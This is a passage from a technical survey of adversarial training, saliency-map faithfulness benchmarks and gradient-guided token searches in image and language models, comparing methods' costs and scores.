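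Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in a collapsed network. Its accuracy dropped sharply under one-step attacks of size 2/255 but stayed high under those of size 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting".

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with only one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small patterns of weights applied across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified fine noise. On a clean image, its ReLU was off at most positions, but faint noise switched it on at nearly half of them. If 10 of 1,000 positions are on without noise, those 10 and another 490 are on with it, and all have equal output weights, the cosine between the filter's gradients with and without noise is 10/√(10 × 500), or 0.14. Setting this filter to zero raised the network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about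 where it had been before the collapse.

### Keeping the gradient aligned

To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which adds to the training loss a penalty on one minus the alignment. It worked on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. The penalty depends on a gradient, so minimising it takes a second backward pass through the first, and training took about three times as long as plain one-step training.

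A remedy that takes less computation is to start each step from a random point. Wong, Rice and Kolter, who identified catastrophic overfitting in 2020, thought this helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by restricting ten-step perturbations to the corners of the budget, where every value moves by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6% with the restriction and 50.5% without it, so variety inside the budget wasn't essential.

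They attribute the benefit of random starts to perturbation length instead. Clipping after a random start shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain one-step training reached 45.4% with a step of 7/255, close to the 45.6% with random starts, but only 36.4% with the full step of 8/255, even though they stopped all three runs before any collapse. At a budget of 10/255, random starts no longer prevented the collapse.

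High alignment may be sufficient to prevent the collapse, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one-step perturbations of 16/255. Robustness kept rising after alignment had dropped considerably. It later declined, then recovered while alignment stayed near zero. When they used GradAlign to keep alignment high, robustness never declined.

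This is weak evidence about large networks, since the network tested was small and much less accurate. The robustness test was also a ten-step attack that follows the gradient, so gradient masking may explain some of the recovery.

### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

With certain additions, one-step training now comes close to multi-step training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods using the same networks, data and training schedule. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training.

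| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 37.3% | 16.6% | 33 minutes |
| One step, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 32 minutes |
| One step with GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 43 minutes |
| Multi-step with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 117 minutes |

LIET takes 37% of the time of multi-step training and loses half a percentage point or less. GradAlign uses up most of the time that the single step saves. NuAT's result on CIFAR-100 shows that a method can work on one dataset and fail on another. The plain one-step result would be even worse if the benchmark didn't keep the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, which can come from before the network's collapse.

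Some newer methods check for the collapse during training. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that produces the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already computes both, so the comparison adds very little computation. In one run, the cosine similarity between them began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy against one-step and multi-step attacks visibly diverged.

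Their method also adjusts the step size. Let v be the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. The method multiplies a base step size by 1/(1 − v), up to a maximum. Without that limit, the new step would reach the peak if the slope changed at a constant rate. In the example above, the slope goes from 4 to −4, so v is −1 and the method halves the step, which then ends at the point of highest loss.

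Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights instead, saving both the current weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, the cosine between the one-step and ten-step directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00 and robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, but accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust. On the straight path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back toward the robust ones.

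Pan's fix is to reset the weights to their average when validation robustness drops by more than 8 points. Together with a stronger one-step method, this reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 without a collapse in four runs. But Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%, and the reset doesn't work for plain one-step training, whose average eventually drifts too. The experiments also show that a weak attack can hide a collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack broke the network.

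The cause is still in dispute. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network learns to respond to. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network loses features that several classes share. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that one-step training is more stable when it fine-tunes a pretrained network than when it starts from scratch.

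Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, point to the norm. They saw the collapse under L-infinity training but not under L2, and link it to gradients that depend on few inputs. They measure this with a participation ratio:

$$PR_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

The ratio is 1 if only one input has a nonzero derivative and d if all d derivatives are equally large. For the gradient (3, −4, 0), it is 1.96. When the ratio is low, the L-infinity step moves many inputs by the full ε even though their derivatives are tiny, so the step points well away from the gradient.

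However, the comparison of norms also changes the length of the perturbation. An L-infinity step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74, about 14 times the L2 limit of 32/255. The shorter distance under L2 could explain much of the stability, as it did for random starts.

### Why robust classifiers can have maps that resemble the image

Gradient maps of robust networks often show the outlines of objects where those of ordinary networks look like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of z·x. Its gradient is z everywhere. A change e takes the input to the decision boundary when z·e = −z·x, and the shortest such change lies along z. Its length is the classifier's robustness at x:

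$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x\cdot z|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the input and the gradient. The same quantity is the length of the input's projection onto the gradient's direction, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. (Gradient alignment, by contrast, compares two gradients.) For the input (3, 4), a classifier with gradient (1, 0) has a robustness of 3, and one with (0.8, −0.6) has none. The highest possible value is 5, for (0.6, 0.8), whose gradient map is a scaled copy of the input.

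This result partly carries over to ReLU networks. Let d be the gradient of the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival. Without bias terms, the lead equals x·d, so the distance to the boundary in the linear approximation is again the length of the projection of x onto d. Bias terms add a constant β to the lead, so the distance can exceed that length by up to |β|/‖d‖. Saliency maps also usually show the gradient of a single logit, which may point in a different direction from d.

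Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks they had made more robust by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, not by adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. But among individual ImageNet photographs, there was no visible relation between alignment and robustness. The median projection was close to zero before the researchers took absolute values, so the gradient pointed against the photograph about as often as along it.

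Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. As with gradient times input, black areas stored as zero contribute nothing to x·z, however much they matter to the classifier. A map that copied the photograph would have the highest possible alignment, whatever parts of the image the network used.

### Training against L-infinity changes favours sparse maps

Another explanation comes from the duality between perturbations and gradients. Within an L-infinity budget, the linear approximation of the loss can rise by at most ε times the L1 norm of its gradient. Gong and colleagues use this to rewrite adversarial training as

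$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)\|_1\right]$$

with an error proportional to ε² if the loss is smooth. The attack thus acts like a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient.

A linear example shows why this penalty favours sparse gradients. Suppose two classes differ by 2 in the first input and by 1 in the second, and the classifier's score must differ by 2 between them. Minimizing the L1 norm of the weights gives (1, 0), which ignores the second input, while minimizing the L2 norm gives (0.8, 0.4), which uses both.

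Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. In their theorem, the number of training examples n and the number of neurons grow to infinity, while the budget ε and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrink to zero at the same rate. The budget mustn't shrink too fast. With n neurons, for instance, ε and the weight decay can both be n^(−1/3). Some subsequence of the best networks then approaches a classifier f with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, f minimises

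$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient over the data. The second measures the complexity of f, and α is the limit of the weight decay divided by ε. In this limit, adversarial training selects among equally accurate classifiers, so it doesn't trade accuracy for sparsity.

The theorem also assumes that the data have a continuous density that is positive throughout the input region, which is doubtful for photographs, and that training finds the best weights or comes very close. Its objective penalises the largest change in the network's output within the budget, whereas standard adversarial training uses the largest loss. Lunk and colleagues found that the two objectives gave very similar results in their experiments, but they haven't extended the proof to standard adversarial training or to deep networks.

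The experiments on deep networks used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Adversarial training with even a small perturbation budget hardly lowered accuracy, but it reduced the gradient's L1 norm and left more of its entries below a fixed threshold. Dividing every derivative by ten would have both effects without changing the rescaled map, so neither result alone proves that maps become sparser. Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on scale, is better evidence. It rose with the L-infinity budget, but not with weight decay or L2 adversarial training.

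Sparse gradients have a low participation ratio, which Mehouachi and Jabari associate with catastrophic overfitting. If they are right, the sparse gradients that L-infinity training encourages make its one-step shortcut for finding perturbations unreliable.

### A cleaner map of a different network

Adversarial training can also make saliency maps less stable in one respect. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each grid of activations, mixes the blurred grids, and adds the result to the originals. The table gives results for plain gradient maps.

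| Dataset and training | Accuracy on clean images | Sparsity (Gini) | Output instability | Faithfulness (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
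| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The Gini index is higher when a few pixels hold most of the importance. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits. ROAD measures how much accuracy falls after removing the pixels that the map ranks highest, so higher values are better.

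Adversarial training made saliency maps much sparser on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but hardly any sparser on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 25.5 points. Maps from the adversarially trained networks changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but more for a given change in the logits. Smoothing reduced the change in the maps per change in the logits, though only by 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and never brought it down to the level of ordinary training.

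On Fashion-MNIST, sparsity (the Gini index) rose from 0.54 to 0.74, while faithfulness (the ROAD score) fell from 0.22 to 0.21. Even a higher ROAD score wouldn't prove that the map was more accurate, because the score also depends on the network. In the linear example, the weights (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) are both correct gradient maps of their own classifiers. Removing the top-ranked input takes away 80% of the first classifier's score difference and all of the second's. The second map would do better on a removal test only because its classifier relies on a single input.

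People may prefer the cleaner maps anyway. In the same paper, 65 graduate students looked at maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they trusted the model's classification based on the explanation. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 for adversarial training with smoothing. But the two adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one.

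Gong and colleagues see it as an advantage that adversarial training changes the network but not how the map is defined. In their example, sparsifying an ordinary network's map afterwards lowered its fidelity to the original gradient by more than 82%. A retrained network's map is still an exact gradient, but of the retrained network, so it can mislead when the ordinary network is the one in use. In the linear example, the cleaner map (1, 0) wrongly implies that the ordinary classifier's second input doesn't matter, although that input supplies a fifth of the score difference.

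Adversarial training can make a map truer in the narrower sense that it agrees better with a full search on the same network. This is more likely when gradient alignment is high, because the gradient at x then stays a good guide over more of the budget. Sparsity doesn't guarantee this agreement, and neither does accuracy under a one-step attack, which rose to 86.7% just as alignment fell to 0.05. Before relying on the map of an adversarially trained network, it is worth measuring the network's gradient alignment and attacking it with a multi-step search.

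## What accuracy does the extra computation buy on images and text?

Whether a search with thousands of passes gives a more accurate map than a single gradient depends on what the map is for. It could be meant to show which change within a budget raises the output most, predict how the output changes when parts of the input are removed, or locate the object the class is named after. For a photograph that a network labelled "chocolate sauce", a map that highlights the spoon correctly predicts that blurring the spoon will lower the score, but it locates the wrong object.

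### Deletion and insertion curves

Many comparisons use the deletion and insertion scores that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). Each score is the average class probability (the area under a curve) as a program removes or restores pixels, starting with those the attribution map ranks highest. With a good map, the probability falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Researchers often subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number.

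Both scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked. Unlike a heatmap, a search also shows whether a pixel should become brighter or darker, and by how much, but neither score measures this.

The insertion and deletion scores can also favour different rankings. Suppose a photograph has three regions. The class probability is 0 with no region visible, 0.5 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second or only the third, 0.6 with the first and one other, 0.9 with the second and third, and 1 with all three. Restoring the first region first gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1, whose average of 0.7 is the best possible insertion score. For deletion, it is better to remove the second region and then the first, which gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.

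No single ranking is right for every number of regions here, because the first region is the best one to keep alone but is not in the best pair. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) proves that if each best set contains all the smaller best sets, the ranking with the highest insertion score gives the best set of every size. This condition can fail when some inputs matter only together.

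The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in the detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, which avoids the sharp edges that appear when a region is restored on a plain canvas. The classifier can mistake an oval region with such edges for a balloon. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports that changing the replacement image altered scores of this kind enough to make it difficult to compare methods reliably.

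### RISE and the pointing game

RISE is also the name of an attribution method, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It multiplies the photograph by N random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability that the masked photograph gets:

$$S(u)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(u)$$

The importance of pixel u is an estimate of the average probability when u is visible. To make each mask, the program smoothly enlarges a small grid of random zeros and ones and shifts it by a random amount. Masking every pixel independently could create adversarial patterns and would require far more samples to cover the possible masks.

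RISE needs no gradients, so it works on a network whose weights are hidden, but every mask takes a forward pass. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks with an 8 by 8 grid. If half of the masks show a given pixel and the predicted probability varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the random error in that pixel's importance is about 0.0045. Halving that error would take 16,000 masks. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, RISE didn't reliably converge for most images, and different mask settings sometimes highlighted different parts of the same image.

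In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its highest value lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and the score is the share of hits. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly highlights the road would then count as a miss.

### Why optimising a score gives an advantage on it

A method that optimises one of these scores has an advantage when researchers judge it by the same score, because it can use anything that raises that score. Zhang and McMillan's unconstrained masks did this by rerouting the computation. On VGG16, the masks had an insertion score of 0.729, while none of eleven established methods exceeded 0.487. Their deletion score of 0.185 was worse than those of all eleven.

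Integrated Gradients had the opposite problem on VGG16, with the best deletion score of the eleven (0.039) and the worst insertion score (0.098). Removing scattered pixels may quickly ruin a photograph even if those pixels aren't enough to identify the object, so a good result on only one score is weak evidence.

A search that optimises something else has no such advantage. Extremal perturbations, the smooth masks of fixed area, took 33.5 seconds per map in the same study. On ResNet-50 they scored 0.516 on insertion, below the 0.563 of Grad-CAM, which needs a single gradient.

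### Thirteen methods on eight image models

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compares thirteen attribution methods on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven vision transformers, which split a photograph into patches and combine information across them. All the methods explained the predicted class on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, although two of the methods work on only one of the models.

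Plain gradients, variants such as SmoothGrad, and class-activation methods such as Grad-CAM were fast, taking about 21 to 40 milliseconds per photograph. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late layer by their average gradients, adds them up and enlarges the resulting coarse grid. Integrated Gradients took 0.48 seconds and RISE took 0.67 seconds. LIME, which fits a linear model to the effects of hiding groups of similar pixels, took 1.5 seconds, and occlusion took 11 seconds.

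Small differences between these times are weak evidence of differences in computation. SmoothGrad averages many gradients, yet its reported time of 20.9 milliseconds is shorter than the 31.9 milliseconds for a single gradient.

The main faithfulness test replaced 224 randomly chosen pixels, 20 times per photograph, and correlated their total importance with the change in output. Average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a rank test found no consistent difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The methods could still differ in faithfulness. Each replacement affected only 0.4% of the pixels, so the output probably changed very little. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of 0.23, and the correlations measured here had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across photographs.

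A second test removed 448 pixels at a time. Averaged over the eight models, the plain gradient had the highest score, 0.14, followed by RISE with 0.11 and occlusion with 0.08. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and Nishankar and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

Their conclusion that computationally intensive perturbation methods bring little practical gain therefore rests mainly on the pointing game. Occlusion averaged 0.84 there, well above the plain gradient's 0.71, but SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM reached 0.87 and 0.88 in less than 30 milliseconds.

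But the pointing game was too easy to settle the comparison, because the boxes covered 59% of the image on average and even a random point usually scored a hit. Grad-CAM had a perfect score on three of the transformers, but only 51% to 60% of the total importance in those maps lay inside the exact outline of the object. Nishankar and colleagues consider this stricter measure more reliable, but they computed it only for gradient and class-activation methods. They also took the absolute value of every map, so a region in an occlusion map counts as important even when removing it raises the score.

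The fast methods were also less dependable across models. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but only 0.55 on one version of EfficientViT, which uses a different form of attention. That is lower than the score of about 0.61 expected from a random point, while occlusion scored 0.88. The extra ten seconds can be worthwhile on a model where the fast method fails.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares methods on 565 photographs and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using a stronger deletion test that removes the top 20% of the map. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies and KernelSHAP both did better than the plain gradient. KernelSHAP divides the photograph into 80 regions and estimates the average effect of adding each one to a random set of the others, which takes 2,208 masked copies. AttnLRP did better than both with one backward pass, modified to use different rules for passing importance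 back through attention layers.

KernelSHAP had the best pointing score, 0.96 against 0.36 for the gradient, even though this test used exact outlines instead of boxes. However, all the pixels in a KernelSHAP region have the same value, and the test counted a hit if any pixel of the top region lay inside the outline. When the test instead checked one pixel drawn at random from that region, KernelSHAP no longer scored best.

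### Optimising the curves directly

Ra-NEM, an October 2026 method from Møller and colleagues, does the search during training instead of repeating it for each photograph. It trains a second network to produce importance maps for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. For each training photograph, it picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that the map ranks highest and replaces the rest. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability that the classifier gives the original class. Since every k is equally likely, the average of this probability over many steps is the area under the insertion curve.

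A tiny change in the importance values usually leaves their order unchanged, so the gradient through the sorting step is usually zero. Møller and colleagues add random noise to the values before sorting, so pixels with similar values sometimes swap places. In the backward pass, they treat the mask as a smooth function of how far each value lies above or below the k-th highest. A pixel just outside the top k can then move up if including it would help.

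Averaged over four image classifiers, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.494 for Ra-NEM, 0.422 for RISE and 0.294 for the plain gradient. Once trained, Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds per photograph, half as long as the gradient. Training takes 700 to 980 seconds, depending on the classifier. On ResNet-50, RISE takes 9.2 seconds per photograph, so Ra-NEM takes less time in total, including training, after about 76 photographs.

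More computation during training also raised the score, though the gains shrank. With one value of k per photograph at each step, training for ResNet-50 took 252 seconds and the score was 0.520. With four values it took 463 seconds and reached 0.596, and with eight it took 967 seconds and reached 0.617. Scores from five repeated runs with six values differed by up to 0.021, so the gain from four values to eight may be partly chance.

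The advantage didn't hold for every classifier. On VGG16, Ra-NEM scored 0.395 and came fifth, while RISE scored 0.532. Møller and colleagues think this may be because Ra-NEM predicts a map for a new photograph without testing it on the classifier.

Ra-NEM's training objective is also almost the same as the score used to evaluate it. A related test measures how many of the top-ranked pixels must be blackened before the label changes. On ResNet-50, the label changed after 17% of the pixels with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with Integrated Gradients. But this is still a deletion test, and Møller and colleagues didn't check for rerouting.

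In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a similar explainer for vision transformers. To stop it from exploiting pixel-level weaknesses in the classifier, they rank the blocks of a grid instead of single pixels, and vary the grid's size and position at random. They compare it with methods including Metric-Driven Attributions, which optimises the deletion and insertion scores separately for each photograph. On ViT-B/16, that search took 13.6 seconds, and its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.456. The trained explainer reached 0.473 in 0.016 seconds. Its higher score may be because it can follow the edges of objects, while the search works on whole patches.

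Refining the explainer's map with three gradient steps on the photograph being explained raised the score further, to 0.527, and took 0.55 seconds in total. But training the explainer had already used about 41 million perturbed images, 32 for each of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. That training makes sense only for someone who needs many maps of one classifier.

### Text

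Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) compares attribution methods on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). On film reviews, a gradient map for the Llama model took 0.63 seconds, and Integrated Gradients with 16 steps took 6.45 seconds. Value Zeroing, which sets token representations to zero and measures the effect, took 45.2 seconds.

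For their main scores, Huang and Chan delete tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution map. Sufficiency is high if the model's output stays close to the original when important tokens are more likely to be kept. Comprehensiveness is high if the output changes a lot when important tokens are more likely to be deleted.

An earlier version of these scores favoured maps with high values everywhere, because those maps kept more tokens. On film reviews, a random map kept 80 tokens on average and the gradient map kept 21. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each map's importance values to a power that gives every map the same average. For example, the values 0.64 and 0.04 average 0.34, but their square roots, 0.8 and 0.2, average 0.5.

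After this correction, sufficiency on Llama was 0.500 for the gradient, 0.504 for Integrated Gradients, 0.495 for Value Zeroing and 0.427 for a random map. The tenfold and seventyfold increases in time brought practically no improvement. Average comprehensiveness was 0.878 for the gradient and 0.766 for Value Zeroing, slightly below the 0.779 of a random map.

One of the five datasets, BoolQ, determines that last result. It asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and its comprehensiveness scores are so much higher than the others' that they dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing leads with 0.568, the gradient and Integrated Gradients both have 0.54, and the random map has 0.502.

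A simpler test gives similar results. It removes 5% of the tokens at a time, most important first, and measures how often the model's answer flips. On film reviews, the average flip rate was 0.262 with Value Zeroing, while the gradient did no better than a random order (0.168 against 0.177). But Value Zeroing took 45 seconds, and the model's raw attention weights scored 0.257 on the same reviews in only 0.31 seconds. On BoolQ, the gradient did better than Value Zeroing, 0.296 against 0.249.

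Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models and took less than 0.4 seconds. However, they chose the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model based on the same scores they report.

### Cost and score side by side

Running times are comparable only within a study. RISE took 0.67 seconds per photograph in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark and 12.8 seconds in Møller and colleagues', probably because the hardware, batching and number of masks differed. The number of passes through the network is a more consistent measure of computation.

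| Study and score | Method | Passes per input | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues: pointing game on eight image models, higher is better | Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 s | 0.71 |
| | Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 s | 0.88 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 1 of each per step | 0.48 s | 0.77 |
| | RISE | 1 forward per mask | 0.67 s | 0.78 |
| | Occlusion | 1 forward per position | 11.0 s | 0.84 |
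| *Playing the Network Backward*: deletion of the top 20% on ViT-B/16, lower is better | Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.02 s | 8.08 |
| | AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | 0.10 s | 6.43 |
| | SmoothGrad | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1.12 s | 7.02 |
| | KernelSHAP | 2,208 forward | 6.71 s | 7.50 |
| Møller and colleagues: insertion minus deletion on four image models, higher is better | Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.008 s | 0.294 |
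| | Ra-NEM, after training | 1 forward, 1 through the explainer | 0.004 s | 0.494 |
| | Smooth mask search | 1 of each per step | 4.67 s | 0.386 |
| | RISE | 1 forward per mask | 12.8 s | 0.422 |
| Huang and Chan: flipped answers on Llama over three datasets, higher is better | Attention weights | 1 forward | 0.31 s | 0.276 |
| | Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.63 s | 0.246 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 16 forward, 16 backward | 6.45 s | 0.245 |
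| | Value Zeroing | Many forward | 45.2 s | 0.286 |

In all four studies, the slowest method beats the plain gradient, but a faster method matches or nearly matches the slowest one, taking at most a tenth of a second on images or a third of a second on text. The plain gradient is the weakest or almost the weakest method in each group, so beating it does little to justify a method that takes hundreds of times longer.

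### The missing comparison

Nearly all of these tests remove inputs. The image tests replace pixels with a colour or a blur, and the text tests delete tokens or set their vectors to zero. The pointing game only compares the map with human annotations. None of the tests changes every input slightly within a budget.

Removal moves the input much further than such a budget allows. If the values in a photograph are typically 0.5, setting half of them to zero moves the input an L2 distance of about 137, compared with 4.6 for changing every value by 3/255. A gradient map can therefore do badly on a deletion test and still show almost exactly which small change would raise the output most. Methods that do well on deletion may be no better at finding that change.

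For ordinary image classifiers and language models, these benchmarks don't measure how much more a searched perturbation raises a unit's output than a one-step perturbation of the same size, or how often the two highlight different inputs. The closest evidence comes from other settings, such as Torop and colleagues' tests of smoothed gradients on a small network and comparisons of one-step and multi-step attacks during adversarial training.

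Measuring both would be practical. At the 0.02 seconds per gradient that *Playing the Network Backward* reports for ViT-B/16, a search with 100 steps and ten restarts would take about 20 seconds per photograph, or less than six hours for 1,000 photographs.

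## How well do gradients predict real interventions inside language models?

Researchers who study language models often use a gradient to predict the effect of a particular change, then make the change and measure what happens. They can replace one token in the prompt with another or change a value inside the network. The image benchmarks don't include this direct comparison between predicted and measured effects.

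### Swapping one token for another

A search over a photograph can brighten a pixel slightly, but a token can't change by a small amount. The smallest possible edit replaces it with a different token, whose embedding may be far away. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose such swaps when they attacked text classifiers. If gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding at position i, then replacing token a with token b changes the output by approximately

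$$(e_b - e_a)\cdot g_i$$

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. Suppose the current token has the embedding (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 2), and two possible replacements have the embeddings (0.5, 1) and (−1, 2). The predicted gains are 1.5 and 2, so the second replacement looks better. But it is also two and a half times as far from the current token, and the linear approximation is less reliable over longer distances. The score doesn't take this into account.

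Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that reads text character by character. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, measuring the effect of every possible single-character swap exactly would take 13,800 forward passes. The gradient estimates all of these effects with one forward and one backward pass. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier label a world news story as science, with 95% confidence.

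To change several characters, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, keeping the ten most promising edited texts at each stage and computing a new gradient for each. This fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when the wrong answer had to reach a confidence of 0.9. Keeping only one text at each stage worked less well.

### Searching for the prompt that most excites a neuron

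Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used the same score to find prompts that activate chosen neurons in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Their search starts from 12 random tokens and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient and list the 512 highest-scoring tokens for each position.
2. Make 32 copies of the prompt, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the list for its position.
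3. Run the model on all the copies and keep the best.

The search uses the gradient only to find candidate swaps, then chooses between them by running forward passes. A full run keeps eight prompts at a time and tests 76,800 over 300 rounds. That took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

Without a further constraint, the search produces gibberish, much as an unrestricted search over pixels produces noise. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for text to which the language model assigns low probability. The right penalty weight varies from neuron to neuron, so they use a different one for each of the eight prompts.

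One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found that it responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which would be hard to find in ordinary text. But across 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random start. Below an activation of 5, the neuron responds to many unrelated prompts, so a single run that reaches only a low activation could mislead us about what the neuron detects.

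Part of the difficulty is that some improvements require swapping two tokens together. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing only one may make the text much less fluent without raising the activation. The same problem occurs with f = x₁x₂ at (0, 0), where changing either input alone leaves f at 0.

Like the images from activation maximisation, these prompts show what the neuron responds to in general. To explain its response to one prompt, Thompson and colleagues used the gradient to propose 32 replacements for each token, then measured how far each one lowered the activation. A token is important if all 32 cause a large drop.

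### How good are the gradient's proposals?

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the proposals on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers took the prompts from earlier searches, tried new swaps from the 1,024 highest-scoring tokens, and recorded which ones actually raised the feature's activation.

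The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, so a better score hardly made an improvement more likely, though the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. The gradient was more useful across the whole vocabulary. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, and the test covered only the best-scoring 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-scoring ranges contained more improvements.

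Another set of swaps came from the model's own predictions of likely words. Some of the helpful swaps, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had very poor gradient scores, so a search limited to high-scoring swaps would miss them.

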